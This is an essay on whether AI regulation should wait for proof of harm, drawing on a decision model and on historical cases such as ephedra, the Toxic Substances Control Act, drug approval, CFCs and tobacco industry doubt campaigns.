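Five of the 17 researchers then worked on the California report, which Newsom had requested around the time of the veto. By June 2025 their emphasis had changed. The report takes no position on any particular bill, but it accepts evidence other than observed harm and recommends policies that generate evidence, including independent testing, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm. It also warns that the opportunity to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely".

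A paper in *Science* the next month, by 20 scholars including Bommasani, continued in this direction. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said the aim was to avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence" and that others had used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation. In less than a year, the evidence-based camp had shifted its focus from the evidence a law needs to laws that would produce it.

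### Where the sceptics stand in 2026

Casado's position has changed the least. In the January podcast, a16z still wanted lawmakers to target harmful uses and leave model development alone until they better understand AI's marginal risks. The firm's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes that enforcement agencies work out how existing law applies to AI and where it falls short before Congress fills the gaps.

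Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their May 2026 essay that precaution is sometimes warranted. They ask for a stronger justification when a restriction rests on anticipated harm, especially when a less restrictive alternative exists. They prefer building resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For example, they suggest paying security experts to find flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

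They doubt that restricting AI companies would achieve much, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation for longer, a government would need to restrict open models and license new releases, and its powers would keep growing as AI advanced.

This argument calls for different work in the meantime, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little of it. They also concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and they warn that policymakers who fail to invest in resilience may be forced to take more drastic measures later. Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly recommend in *Radical Optionality* that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building up their capacity.

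Ben Lorica, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes himself as cautious about new regulation and thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that a ban on self-improving AI would mean anything without an enforceable definition. It is unclear, for example, whether the ban would apply to a programmer who uses an AI agent to improve the process that trains the next model. But after this year's incidents with AI agents, he supports several measures, mostly process rules: security requirements for training, mandatory reports of serious incidents (including those inside companies), and access to unreleased models for independent evaluators.

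### Precaution in both directions

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection to acting early. He criticized the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible danger before science has established it. He argued that strong forms of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. A country that gives up nuclear power as a precaution may burn more coal. An agency that holds back a new drug until it is sure the drug is safe protects some patients but leaves others without a treatment they need. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some of these dangers and overlook the rest.

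The same is true of AI, where a restriction might both prevent an attack and delay a medical discovery. But Sunstein's objection doesn't make waiting the safe default, because waiting has risks too.

He also kept a narrower principle for catastrophes. When officials can identify a catastrophic outcome but can't assign it a probability, he thought they could reasonably guard against the worst case, as long as they considered the costs and new risks of the precautions. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments against restrictions is that nobody can put a credible probability on AI catastrophe. That fits his condition quite well, so the same argument could support some precautions if they are cheap enough.

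### When is waiting rational?

A simple model helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a regulator can adopt a rule now or wait for better evidence, and let

- *p* be the chance that the hazard is real;
- *q* be the chance that, if it is real, the harm strikes during the wait;
- *e* be the share of the loss that the rule averts;
- *L* be the loss; and
- *C* be the cost of the rule.

Assume that waiting reveals the truth unless the harm strikes first.

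If the regulator acts now, society pays *C* for certain and still faces an expected loss of *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, because the rule averts only part of the harm. If the regulator waits, there are three possibilities. When the hazard isn't real, society pays nothing. When it is real and strikes first, society loses all of *L*. When it is real but the evidence arrives in time, the regulator adopts the rule then, so society pays *C* and loses (1 − *e*)*L*. Comparing the expected costs shows that acting now is better when

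*p·q·e·L* > *C*·[1 − *p*(1 − *q*)].

The left side is the loss that only an early rule would prevent. The right side is the cost of the rule multiplied by the chance that a regulator who waits never needs to impose it.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the hazard is real, in which case the loss would be $1 trillion, and a rule costing $10 billion would avert half of it. The expected losses averted by an early rule then equal its expected extra cost when *q* is about 39%. If *q* is 20%, an early rule averts $5 billion in expected losses at an expected extra cost of $9.6 billion, so the regulator should wait. If *q* is 60%, it averts $15 billion at an expected extra cost of $9.8 billion, so the regulator should act.

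The break-even point moves a long way when *p* or *C* changes:

| Chance that the hazard is real (*p*) | Cost of the rule (*C*) | Break-even *q* |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.38% | $10 billion | None; waiting is always better |
| 3% | $10 billion | 66% |
| 5% | $10 billion | 39% |
| 12% | $10 billion | 15% |
| 5% | $1 billion | 4% |
| 5% | $25 billion | 100% |

The values of 0.38%, 3% and 12% come from the forecasting tournament, where they were estimates of the probability of extinction. A loss of $1 trillion is far too low for extinction, so the results aren't advice about that risk. But they show that well-informed people disagree by enough to reverse the decision.

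Much of the dispute over waiting is therefore about *p*, *q* and *C*. Casado thinks the dangers are mostly hypothetical and that regulation is expensive. People who fear a sudden jump in AI's abilities expect a high *q*, because harm could come before the evidence. A longer wait also raises *q*. If a real hazard has a 10% chance of striking each year, *q* passes 39% after about four years and eight months.

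The proof-of-harm trap is the extreme case, in which *q* is effectively 100% because only the harm counts as proof. The regulator should then act now if *p·e·L* is greater than *C*, as it is in the example, where *p·e·L* is $25 billion and *C* is $10 billion. Waiting has value only if useful evidence can arrive before the harm and the regulator is allowed to act on it.

### What the sum leaves out

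The model assumes that an early rule works as well as a later one, which Newsom doubted. If ignorance makes the early rule avert only a quarter of the loss instead of half, and the regulator can't improve it afterwards, the break-even *q* rises from 39% to 90%. This may be the best argument for waiting, because it holds even for people who think the danger is real.

The model also assumes that the regulator can't recover the cost of a mistaken rule. If repealing the rule once the hazard proved imaginary saved half of that cost, the break-even *q* would fall to about 19%. A rule that expires unless the legislature renews it is therefore easier to justify on weak evidence than a permanent one.

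Some losses are hard to express in dollars, and the break-even *q* depends on the value chosen for *L*. Raising *L* to $10 trillion lowers the break-even *q* to 4%, and if *L* is infinite, any nonzero chance of disaster justifies any finite cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal. The model also leaves out how costs are distributed. Users of open models might bear most of the cost of a restriction that protects everyone.

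A regulator also doesn't have to rely on probabilities alone. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) notes that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risk and recommends other tools for handling the uncertainty. Even within this model, officials only need to judge whether *q* is above or below the break-even point, though that is hard in the example.

On climate change, Bommasani and colleagues cite the Stern Review, a study for the British government, which estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of world output a year and inaction would cost 5% or more. No one has comparable figures for frontier AI. A cheap rule that produces evidence can be justified with less precise estimates, because a low *C* makes it worthwhile even at a low *q*. It may also produce the evidence sooner. This helps explain why Lorica and the California report's writers both support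 incident reporting, though they start from quite different views of the danger.

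## How have regulators of other products fared when they had to prove harm first?

American law has placed quite different burdens of proof on the regulators of supplements, industrial chemicals and medicines, so the history of these products is a rough guide to how often useful evidence arrives in time. It is only rough because the products themselves also differ.

### Ephedra

Ephedra is a shrub that contains ephedrine and related stimulants. In the 1990s many Americans took it in pills to lose weight or do better at sports. It was easy to suspect that the pills were dangerous, since ephedrine had been a licensed drug for decades and such stimulants raise blood pressure and heart rate. But as with stevia supplements, the 1994 law required the FDA to prove a "significant or unreasonable risk".

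The FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) recounts the agency's earlier attempt to restrict these stimulants. In June 1997 the FDA proposed to ban supplements with 8 milligrams or more per serving and to require labels telling users to stop after seven days. It relied heavily on adverse event reports, which describe illnesses that followed the use of a product. In 1999 the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, agreed that there was cause for concern but criticized the FDA for basing the dose and duration limits on such reports. The FDA withdrew those limits in April 2000.

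The criticism was fair. People who take no supplements also have strokes, so a stroke after a pill doesn't show that the pill caused it, let alone which dose would have been safe. But the reports also understated the problem. In 2001 the health department's inspector general found that such reporting systems typically detect only a small proportion of events.

Better evidence arrived in 2003. Researchers at RAND, a research organisation, reviewed the reports and found 21 cases in which the patient had taken ephedra or ephedrine within the previous day and an investigation had excluded other explanations with reasonable certainty. These included heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The GAO examined records of customer calls kept by one manufacturer, Metabolife. Callers reported at least one adverse event in 14,684 of them, and the GAO identified 92 serious events. Where the records gave the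 amount taken, most of the people with serious problems had followed the label. Much of the evidence was therefore in a company's files, and Congress didn't require supplement makers to report serious adverse events to the FDA until December 2006.

The FDA banned ephedra supplements in February 2004, and the ban took effect that April, nearly seven years after the first proposal. The agency pointed out that the law had never required it to prove actual harm to specific people. It had to show only that the risks outweighed the benefits. The best-supported benefit was modest, short-term weight loss, so a fairly small risk of a heart attack was enough.

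Nutraceutical, a Utah supplement company, sued over the FDA's ephedra ban. In April 2005 a federal judge ruled that the FDA should not have weighed risks against benefits and that it had no evidence of an unreasonable risk at 10 milligrams a day, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Court Backs FDAs Ephedra Ban, Risk-Benefit Ruling*. An appeals court reversed the ruling on August 17, 2006. Nutraceutical then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* shows that the low doses were still in dispute. A seller can usually find a version of a product that nobody has studied, and may be able to restart the argument with it if the regulator has to prove the risk of each version separately.

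The wait produced a rule that was better supported and stricter than the 1997 proposal, which would have left weaker pills on sale, but people kept taking the strong pills in the meantime.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict any industrial chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk". About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the agency began its reviews in 1979. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2006), Government Accountability Office testimony to the Senate, reported that the EPA had since required tests of fewer than 200 of them and had banned or limited only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

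At that pace, the EPA would have needed more than 8,000 years to order tests of all 62,000 chemicals. Many of them presumably didn't need testing, but the agency often lacked the data to tell which. Companies had no general duty to produce that data, and if they tested a chemical anyway and found it wasn't toxic, they generally didn't have to submit the result.

To order a test, the EPA had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment might be substantially exposed to it. The second alternative, which accounts of the law often leave out, required no suspicion of harm. Even so, the EPA had to issue a formal rule for each test requirement, and its officials told the GAO this could take 2 to 10 years. Industry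 representatives thought the agency's powers were adequate, because it could demand whatever data companies already had and then decide whether to order more. The officials replied that this meant writing two rules instead of one.

Even with a test result, the EPA had to prove unreasonable risk with "substantial evidence". Officials said this standard was so high that it generally discouraged them from trying. A court had overturned the agency's 1989 asbestos rule, which probably discouraged them further.

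The EPA did much more about chemicals that were not yet on the market. Companies had to notify the agency 90 days before they began to make a new chemical, but they didn't have to test it, so the agency's scientists often estimated its toxicity from chemicals with a similar structure. Stephenson warned that these estimates were not always accurate. Still, the reviews led to some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals, compared with restrictions on five old ones. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since "some action" includes steps much milder than a ban, but the gap is so large that timing must explain part of it. A company that hasn't started production has no customers to lose and wants to settle the agency's doubts quickly, while the maker of a chemical already used in thousands of products benefits from prolonging the dispute.

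The EPA later tried to make more use of its existing powers. GAO's 2013 testimony, *Chemical Regulation*, reported that the agency had required tests of 34 more chemicals since 2009. It had also chosen 83 existing chemicals for risk assessment, but assessing them would take at least ten years at the agency's pace at the time.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first finding a risk, and it has deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) explains that the agency must also formally determine the risk of each new chemical before anyone may manufacture it. Under the old law, a company could go ahead if the agency did nothing for 90 days.

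The EPA gained new powers without the staff to use them. The GAO found that the agency had missed most of its deadlines for existing chemicals since 2016. For new chemicals, it typically met the deadline in less than 10% of the reviews it completed between 2017 and 2022. Because companies must now wait for the EPA's decision, its delays can keep safe chemicals off the market as well as dangerous ones. *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews* (Borst, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the EPA was trying to speed up its overdue reviews of existing chemicals with a new method, which a watchdog group called a safety shortcut. Two months later, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

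### How drugs came to need approval

Medicines are the usual example of a product that companies must prove safe before selling it, but Congress adopted that rule only after a disaster. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required the company to test the mixture. The FDA could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A bill to strengthen the drug law had been before Congress since 1933, and it passed in 1938. From then on, companies had to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, although they could go ahead if the FDA did not object in time.

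Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, tested this system in 1960. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. Meanwhile, doctors in Europe discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It injured about 10,000 children worldwide but relatively few in the United States, where it never went on general sale. Kelsey didn't have to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, and in 1960 she couldn't have done so.

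Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that each new drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's approval for it. This was an odd response, since the safety review had largely succeeded and thalidomide did work as a sedative. Still, it suggests that legislators can fall into the proof-of-harm trap too. An agency may have the power to act early only because an earlier disaster persuaded Congress to grant it.

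The 1962 law had drawbacks. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many useful drugs had reached patients in Britain years before they reached patients in the United States, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year had fallen by more than half after 1962. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. His critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had also fallen in countries that did not change their laws. Later comparisons with Britain found that research productivity had declined more steeply in the United States, so regulation probably explains some but not all of the fall.

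Congress eventually shortened the lag without changing the burden of proof. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that allow the FDA to hire more reviewers, and approvals have become much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved more years of life than could have been lost because of them, even on pessimistic assumptions about the drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Much of the harm from the strict regime had therefore come from a shortage of staff, a problem the EPA also has with new chemicals.

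### The ozone layer

In one case, governments acted on a prediction of harm. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the propellant in many spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed ozone loss from CFCs when US agencies banned them from most aerosols in 1978. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica seven years later.

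The EPA issued its part of the ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the same law it found so hard to use against other chemicals, so the burden of proof did not always prevent early action. But CFCs were an unusually good candidate for early action. Chemists could check the main reactions in a laboratory, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences had supported the theory in 1976, and manufacturers had cheap substitutes for CFCs in spray cans.

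Governments delayed restricting CFCs where substitutes cost more. Companies kept using CFCs in refrigerators and foam, and many countries did not restrict CFC aerosols at all. Governments agreed on worldwide limits only in 1987, after the discovery of the ozone hole. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the damage continued long after production fell.

### How often are the alarms false?

These stories could mislead, because people remember the warnings that came true. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) mostly covers cases in which officials ignored a warning. Its editors acknowledged that the first volume, from 2001, had left out false alarms. They had invited industry representatives to submit some but received no suitable examples.

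To fill the gap, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Just four cases passed. The rest of their list divides as follows:

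| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---:|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Action against one risk created another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The ozone layer is among the 28 real risks, since a 1994 book had dismissed it as a false alarm.

The most damaging of the four began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. One of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there had been reports of 107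 cases and six deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed his idea. Some members thought that distributing the vaccine would take too long if they waited for such a sign.

The other three were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, long delays in approving irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra corn because of a blight that did much less damage than officials had feared. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings.

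The review's count does not support quite so strong a conclusion. It treats an alarm as false only if it has been proven false, so the 32 undecided cases all count against the critics of regulation. If all of those turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from 4 to as many as 36. Among the 32 cases in which the review did decide whether the original fear was justified, one in eight was a false alarm. That rate is still low, but it is nearly three times the headline figure of 4 in 88.

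Some of the 28 risks counted as real are doubtful too. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the review had labelled highly uncertain risks as real. For example, that version had accepted regulators' assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the risks of dioxin were real. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could pass as real by such criteria.

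Most of the cases on the list came from four works on health scares and overregulation. If those writers picked their best examples, it is telling that so few held up. But they could hardly write about products that a rule kept anyone from developing, so the list probably misses some of the most damaging mistakes. The missed warnings in the European Environment Agency's volumes are a separate, hand-picked set, so we can't tell from these sources which kind of error is more common.

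Estimating how often regulators act on false alarms would require a random sample of precautionary rules. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, argued for random sampling in response to a different book, which compared American and European regulation through prominent cases. They listed 2,878 risks, drew 100 at random and found that the book's main pattern, in which America and Europe swapped places as the stricter regulator, appeared in only five. They measured which side was stricter but not whether the strictness was justified.

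### What made delay costly

Delay did the most harm when a product spread widely before anyone had a duty to study it. The 62,000 old chemicals are the clearest example. AI has spread faster than most of them did, but its developers run tests and publish some of the results, which chemical companies seldom did voluntarily. However, AI developers also choose many of the tests and decide how much to reveal. Metabolife's call records show why it is risky to rely on what a company volunteers.

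Latency, the time between exposure and visible harm, made it even harder to prove harm from chemicals that may cause cancer after decades of use. Only some AI harms have this delay. Cyberattacks and fraud do their damage quickly, while effects on jobs or on people's ability to think for themselves might take years to show. Ephedra's harms were also quick, but they were hard to prove because heart attacks and strokes are common anyway. An AI model that made fraud somewhat more frequent would pose the same problem, since investigators would have to separate the extra cases from those that would have happened without it.

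New products replace old ones faster in frontier AI than in chemicals. Chemicals that were on the market in 1979 stayed there for decades, so the weak rules for existing products mattered a lot. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a rule that covered only new models would soon cover most use. The exceptions are models with published weights, which people can keep running for as long as they like.

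AI also lacks the kind of science that justified early action on CFCs. Molina and Rowland could describe each chemical step from a spray can to the loss of ozone, so the EPA had a stronger case for acting in 1978 than a regulator would have for acting on a prediction about AI.

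## How do companies use a demand for proof to delay rules, and is it happening in AI?

When the state has to prove harm, a company only has to keep the evidence inconclusive to delay rules. It doesn't have to show that its product is safe. Some industries have worked hard at this through manufactured doubt, which is an organised effort by an interested party to make evidence of harm look weaker or more disputed than it is.

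Suppose a judge thinks a product is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The regulator presents a study whose result is four times as likely if the product is dangerous as if it is safe, which raises the judge's estimate of the probability of danger to 80%. The company responds with an equally strong study pointing the other way, which brings the estimate back to 50%. That one study is enough for the company to win if the regulator has to show that danger is more likely than not, but it wouldn't be enough if the company had to prove safety. The judge would trust the company's study less after learning that the company had paid for five and published only this one, so companies have a reason to hide both the funding and the other four studies.

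Michaels and Monforton (2005), in *Manufacturing Uncertainty*, mostly describe the conduct of industry, but they concede that environmental activists sometimes demand certainty that a product will do no harm, which can hold up useful science. Sponsoring, publishing and criticising research is expensive, so companies are likely to do more of it than public health groups, according to a European Environment Agency chapter on tobacco.

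### The tobacco industry's "open question"

In December 1953 the heads of the main American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, according to *Conspiring to Fight Science*. Newspapers and magazines were reporting research that linked smoking to lung cancer. The companies hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, and on January 4, 1954 they published a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country.

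*A Frank Statement*, reproduced by Frontline, sounds reasonable. In it, the tobacco companies promised to pay for research and to cooperate with public health officials. They said they believed their products were not harmful but didn't claim to have shown it. They wrote that the authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes".

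In 1954, the tobacco companies' claim that the link between smoking and disease was unproven was partly true. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the federal judgment against the industry, found that scientists reached no consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. The judge objected that the companies acknowledged the link in their own documents while denying it in public, and that they kept denying it after scientists reached consensus. The D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), describes an "open question" position that lasted more than forty years.

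Some tobacco insiders put the strategy in writing. A 1969 proposal from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson includes the line "Doubt is our product" and describes doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The writer also hoped that a controversy would create an opening for "the real facts about smoking and health", according to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, so he may have believed his own side. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's lobby group, described the method as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*.

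The US government sued the companies in 1999 under a racketeering law. The trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits, and in August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. The government failed to prove some of its allegations, including that the companies had deliberately kept less hazardous designs off the market. The appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009, 55 years after the advertisement.

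In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced similar tactics through later disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Casper and colleagues quote the historians' observation that "you can never prove anything about the future". A company that disputes a forecast therefore has an easier job than the cigarette makers, who were disputing the cause of deaths that had already happened.

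### Paying for research

The 1954 advertisement announced a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it had awarded more than $130 million in grants and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) write in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, such as the basic science of cancer, and that lawyers usually chose the projects. The industry also looked for other causes to blame, including pet birds. Much of the funded science was good, which made it useful to the industry. Jurors in a 1990 trial in Mississippi saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

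In the 1990s, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was considering a rule on secondhand smoke in workplaces. The tobacco industry argued that workplace restrictions were unnecessary, citing a study in 16 cities as evidence that people breathed in less smoke at work than at home. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* (Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006) used internal company documents to trace the study's origins to R.J. Reynolds. The published analysis had combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, which lowered the average exposure at work. In a 2007 reply, Barnes and colleagues wrote that a proper analysis of the same data showed that smoke-free policies would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers and nearly eliminate it for most others.

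So the conclusion could be wrong even if the measurements were sound. A regulator with only the published averages could not have found the error.

### Reanalysing hostile studies

In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that nonsmoking women married to smokers died of lung cancer more often than those married to nonsmokers. *Japanese Legacy Cohorts* recounts how tobacco companies recruited friendly scientists to try to discredit the result, but the finding held up.

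Philip Morris later wanted the raw data from another study of secondhand smoke and lung cancer, led by Elizabeth Fontham, according to the public health blog The Pump Handle (2007). *Legislating "sound science"* (Baba, Cook and colleagues, 2005) found that the company campaigned for laws to open up confidential research data, so that it could reanalyse the data by standards the industry had written.

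Asking for the data behind an important study is a normal part of science. Barnes and colleagues did much the same with the 16 Cities Study. But anyone who can choose the method after seeing the data can usually find an analysis that shrinks or removes an effect. If the regulator bears the burden of proof, one such analysis may be enough to reopen the question.

### Demanding certainty

Reye's syndrome is a rare disease that attacks the brain and liver of children recovering from viral infections. In 1980 doctors reported 555 American cases, and about a third of children with the disease died. By then, four studies had found it more often in children who took aspirin for flu or chicken pox, and the federal Centers for Disease Control alerted doctors to the link.

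Aspirin makers listed 17 flaws in the four studies and asked for better ones. Michaels and Monforton report that the industry, with help from the White House budget office, delayed a public education campaign by two years and mandatory warning labels by four. The industry also paid for a public service announcement saying that no medication had been "proven to cause Reye's". A consumer group's lawsuit led to the labels in 1986, and the disease has since almost vanished.

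Some of the 17 flaws may well have been real. But the government only wanted to print a warning about aspirin, and parents could give their children a different medicine. A measure that imposes so little burden needs much weaker evidence than a ban does, yet the industry asked for the same certainty it might have demanded before a ban.

A company can also offer its clean record as proof of safety. In 1973 OSHA proposed to regulate dichlorobenzidine, a dye chemical that caused cancer in animals. Its makers replied that nobody could attribute "a single case" of cancer to it. One of them, Upjohn, had switched to the chemical only in the mid-1960s, and bladder cancer takes much longer than that to appear. By 1985 cases were appearing among workers who had never handled the chemical it replaced, and a 1995 study found eight times the expected rate. The makers' statement could have been true in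 1973 without being evidence of safety.

### Withholding findings

*The disinformation playbook* (Reed, Hendlin and colleagues, 2021) reports that Johnson & Johnson knew by 1971 that its talcum baby powder contained traces of a form of asbestos. Over 15 years the company failed to tell the FDA about at least 12 independent tests that had found asbestos in the powder, so the agency lacked the information it needed to decide whether to act. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the powder in North America in 2020 but maintained that it was safe.

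If the regulator has to prove harm, a test result that the company keeps secret protects it as well as a favourable one would. Moving the burden of proof to the company does not fully solve this, because the company can submit its best results and leave out the rest. But a company with no results would have to obtain some.

### Slowing agencies with rules about data

The Data Quality Act, a few paragraphs that Congress passed in 2000, requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish and to answer complaints about it. The lobbyist Jim Tozzi, who wrote the act, later said, "There's no doubt that we were funded by industry," according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Learning to Love the Data Quality Act*. Baba and colleagues found that Philip Morris had helped draft the act.

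*Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities* explains that private research comes under the law once an agency relies on it. So one of the researchers in UCSF's *Unprecedented industry-backed laws limit public safety, study shows* (2005) was only partly right to complain that the law covered research the government sponsors but not research that industry pays for. A company can still use its own study in advertisements or in court without meeting the law's standard, while an agency has to meet it before it can use anything.

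An industry can delay an agency without any new law. Philip Morris used a strategy it called "sand in the gears", which combined political pressure with procedural objections. Landman and Glantz (2009) found that this strategy delayed the EPA's assessment of secondhand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992.

Every method here misuses something that regulators need. Agencies do publish weak evidence, and auditors were right to criticize the FDA's first ephedra proposal. A complaint about data quality may be correct even when the person making it mainly wants delay.

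### Industry money in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for the same pattern in AI. They checked the web pages and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto and recorded who had received money from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They define "direct funding" as a grant or award to the professor. "Any tie" also includes past employment, such as internships and consulting, and support during graduate study.

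| Professors | Direct funding, where known | Any tie, where known | Any tie, if every unknown case had none |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

The 97% figure that writers usually quote is based on 33 professors who had written on AI ethics, and it counts a summer internship years ago as a tie. Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't find enough information on another 16. Direct funding was as common among professors who had written on AI ethics as among AI researchers overall, so the figures provide no evidence that companies singled out their potential critics. The four universities are also among the richest in the field, and the data end in 2020, before the boom in frontier AI.

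Given these numbers, a government would have had trouble finding an AI expert with no industry connections at these universities. The numbers don't measure whether the money changes what researchers conclude. Reed and colleagues cite evidence from other fields, chiefly medicine, that industry-funded studies more often favour the sponsor's product. Testing this for AI would require comparing studies of the same question with and without industry funding, which Abdalla and Abdalla did not attempt. They also don't claim that technology companies intend to influence academics. We know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced them to hand over their files.

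Some evidence is more direct. Leaked documents showed that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on certain topics and to consult its policy and public relations teams. Mark Zuckerberg apologised to Congress for Facebook's failure to prevent abuse, but did not mention that employees had earlier discussed companies that broke its data collection rules and had named Cambridge Analytica, the firm at the centre of the scandal. Hiscott points to reports from 2025 that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of an AI model to a public ranking and released a different one.

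US school districts make a more serious allegation in lawsuit filings made public in November 2025. They say Meta ended a 2020 research project after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta replied that it stopped the project because the method was flawed. That could be true, as it could have been of the aspirin studies, but outsiders can't judge a study that a company doesn't release.

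These cases concern social media and marketing more than the dangers of frontier AI. They show that technology companies sometimes shape or withhold inconvenient findings, but not that they have run a coordinated campaign like the cigarette makers'.

### Do similar words show similar conduct?

Casper and colleagues print three statements that ask for more evidence before the government acts, with identifying words removed, and invite readers to guess the source of each. The statements are quite hard to tell apart. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to California's SB 1047.

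But this is weak evidence about anybody's motives, because a person who honestly thinks the evidence is thin will say so in much the same words as a person who is paid to say it. Casper and colleagues themselves warn readers not to judge advocates of evidence-based policy by quotations taken out of context.

The historical examples are also a biased sample, because historians of manufactured doubt write about products that turned out to be dangerous. Saccharin turned out not to be, and a manufacturer who asked for better evidence about it was right. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to believe that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". He knew his own industry, but he was wrong to say "always". Companies are also not the only ones to use this tactic. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) argue in *The science of spin* that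 the US government had its own interest in playing down the risks of perchlorate, a rocket fuel ingredient with which the military had contaminated drinking water.

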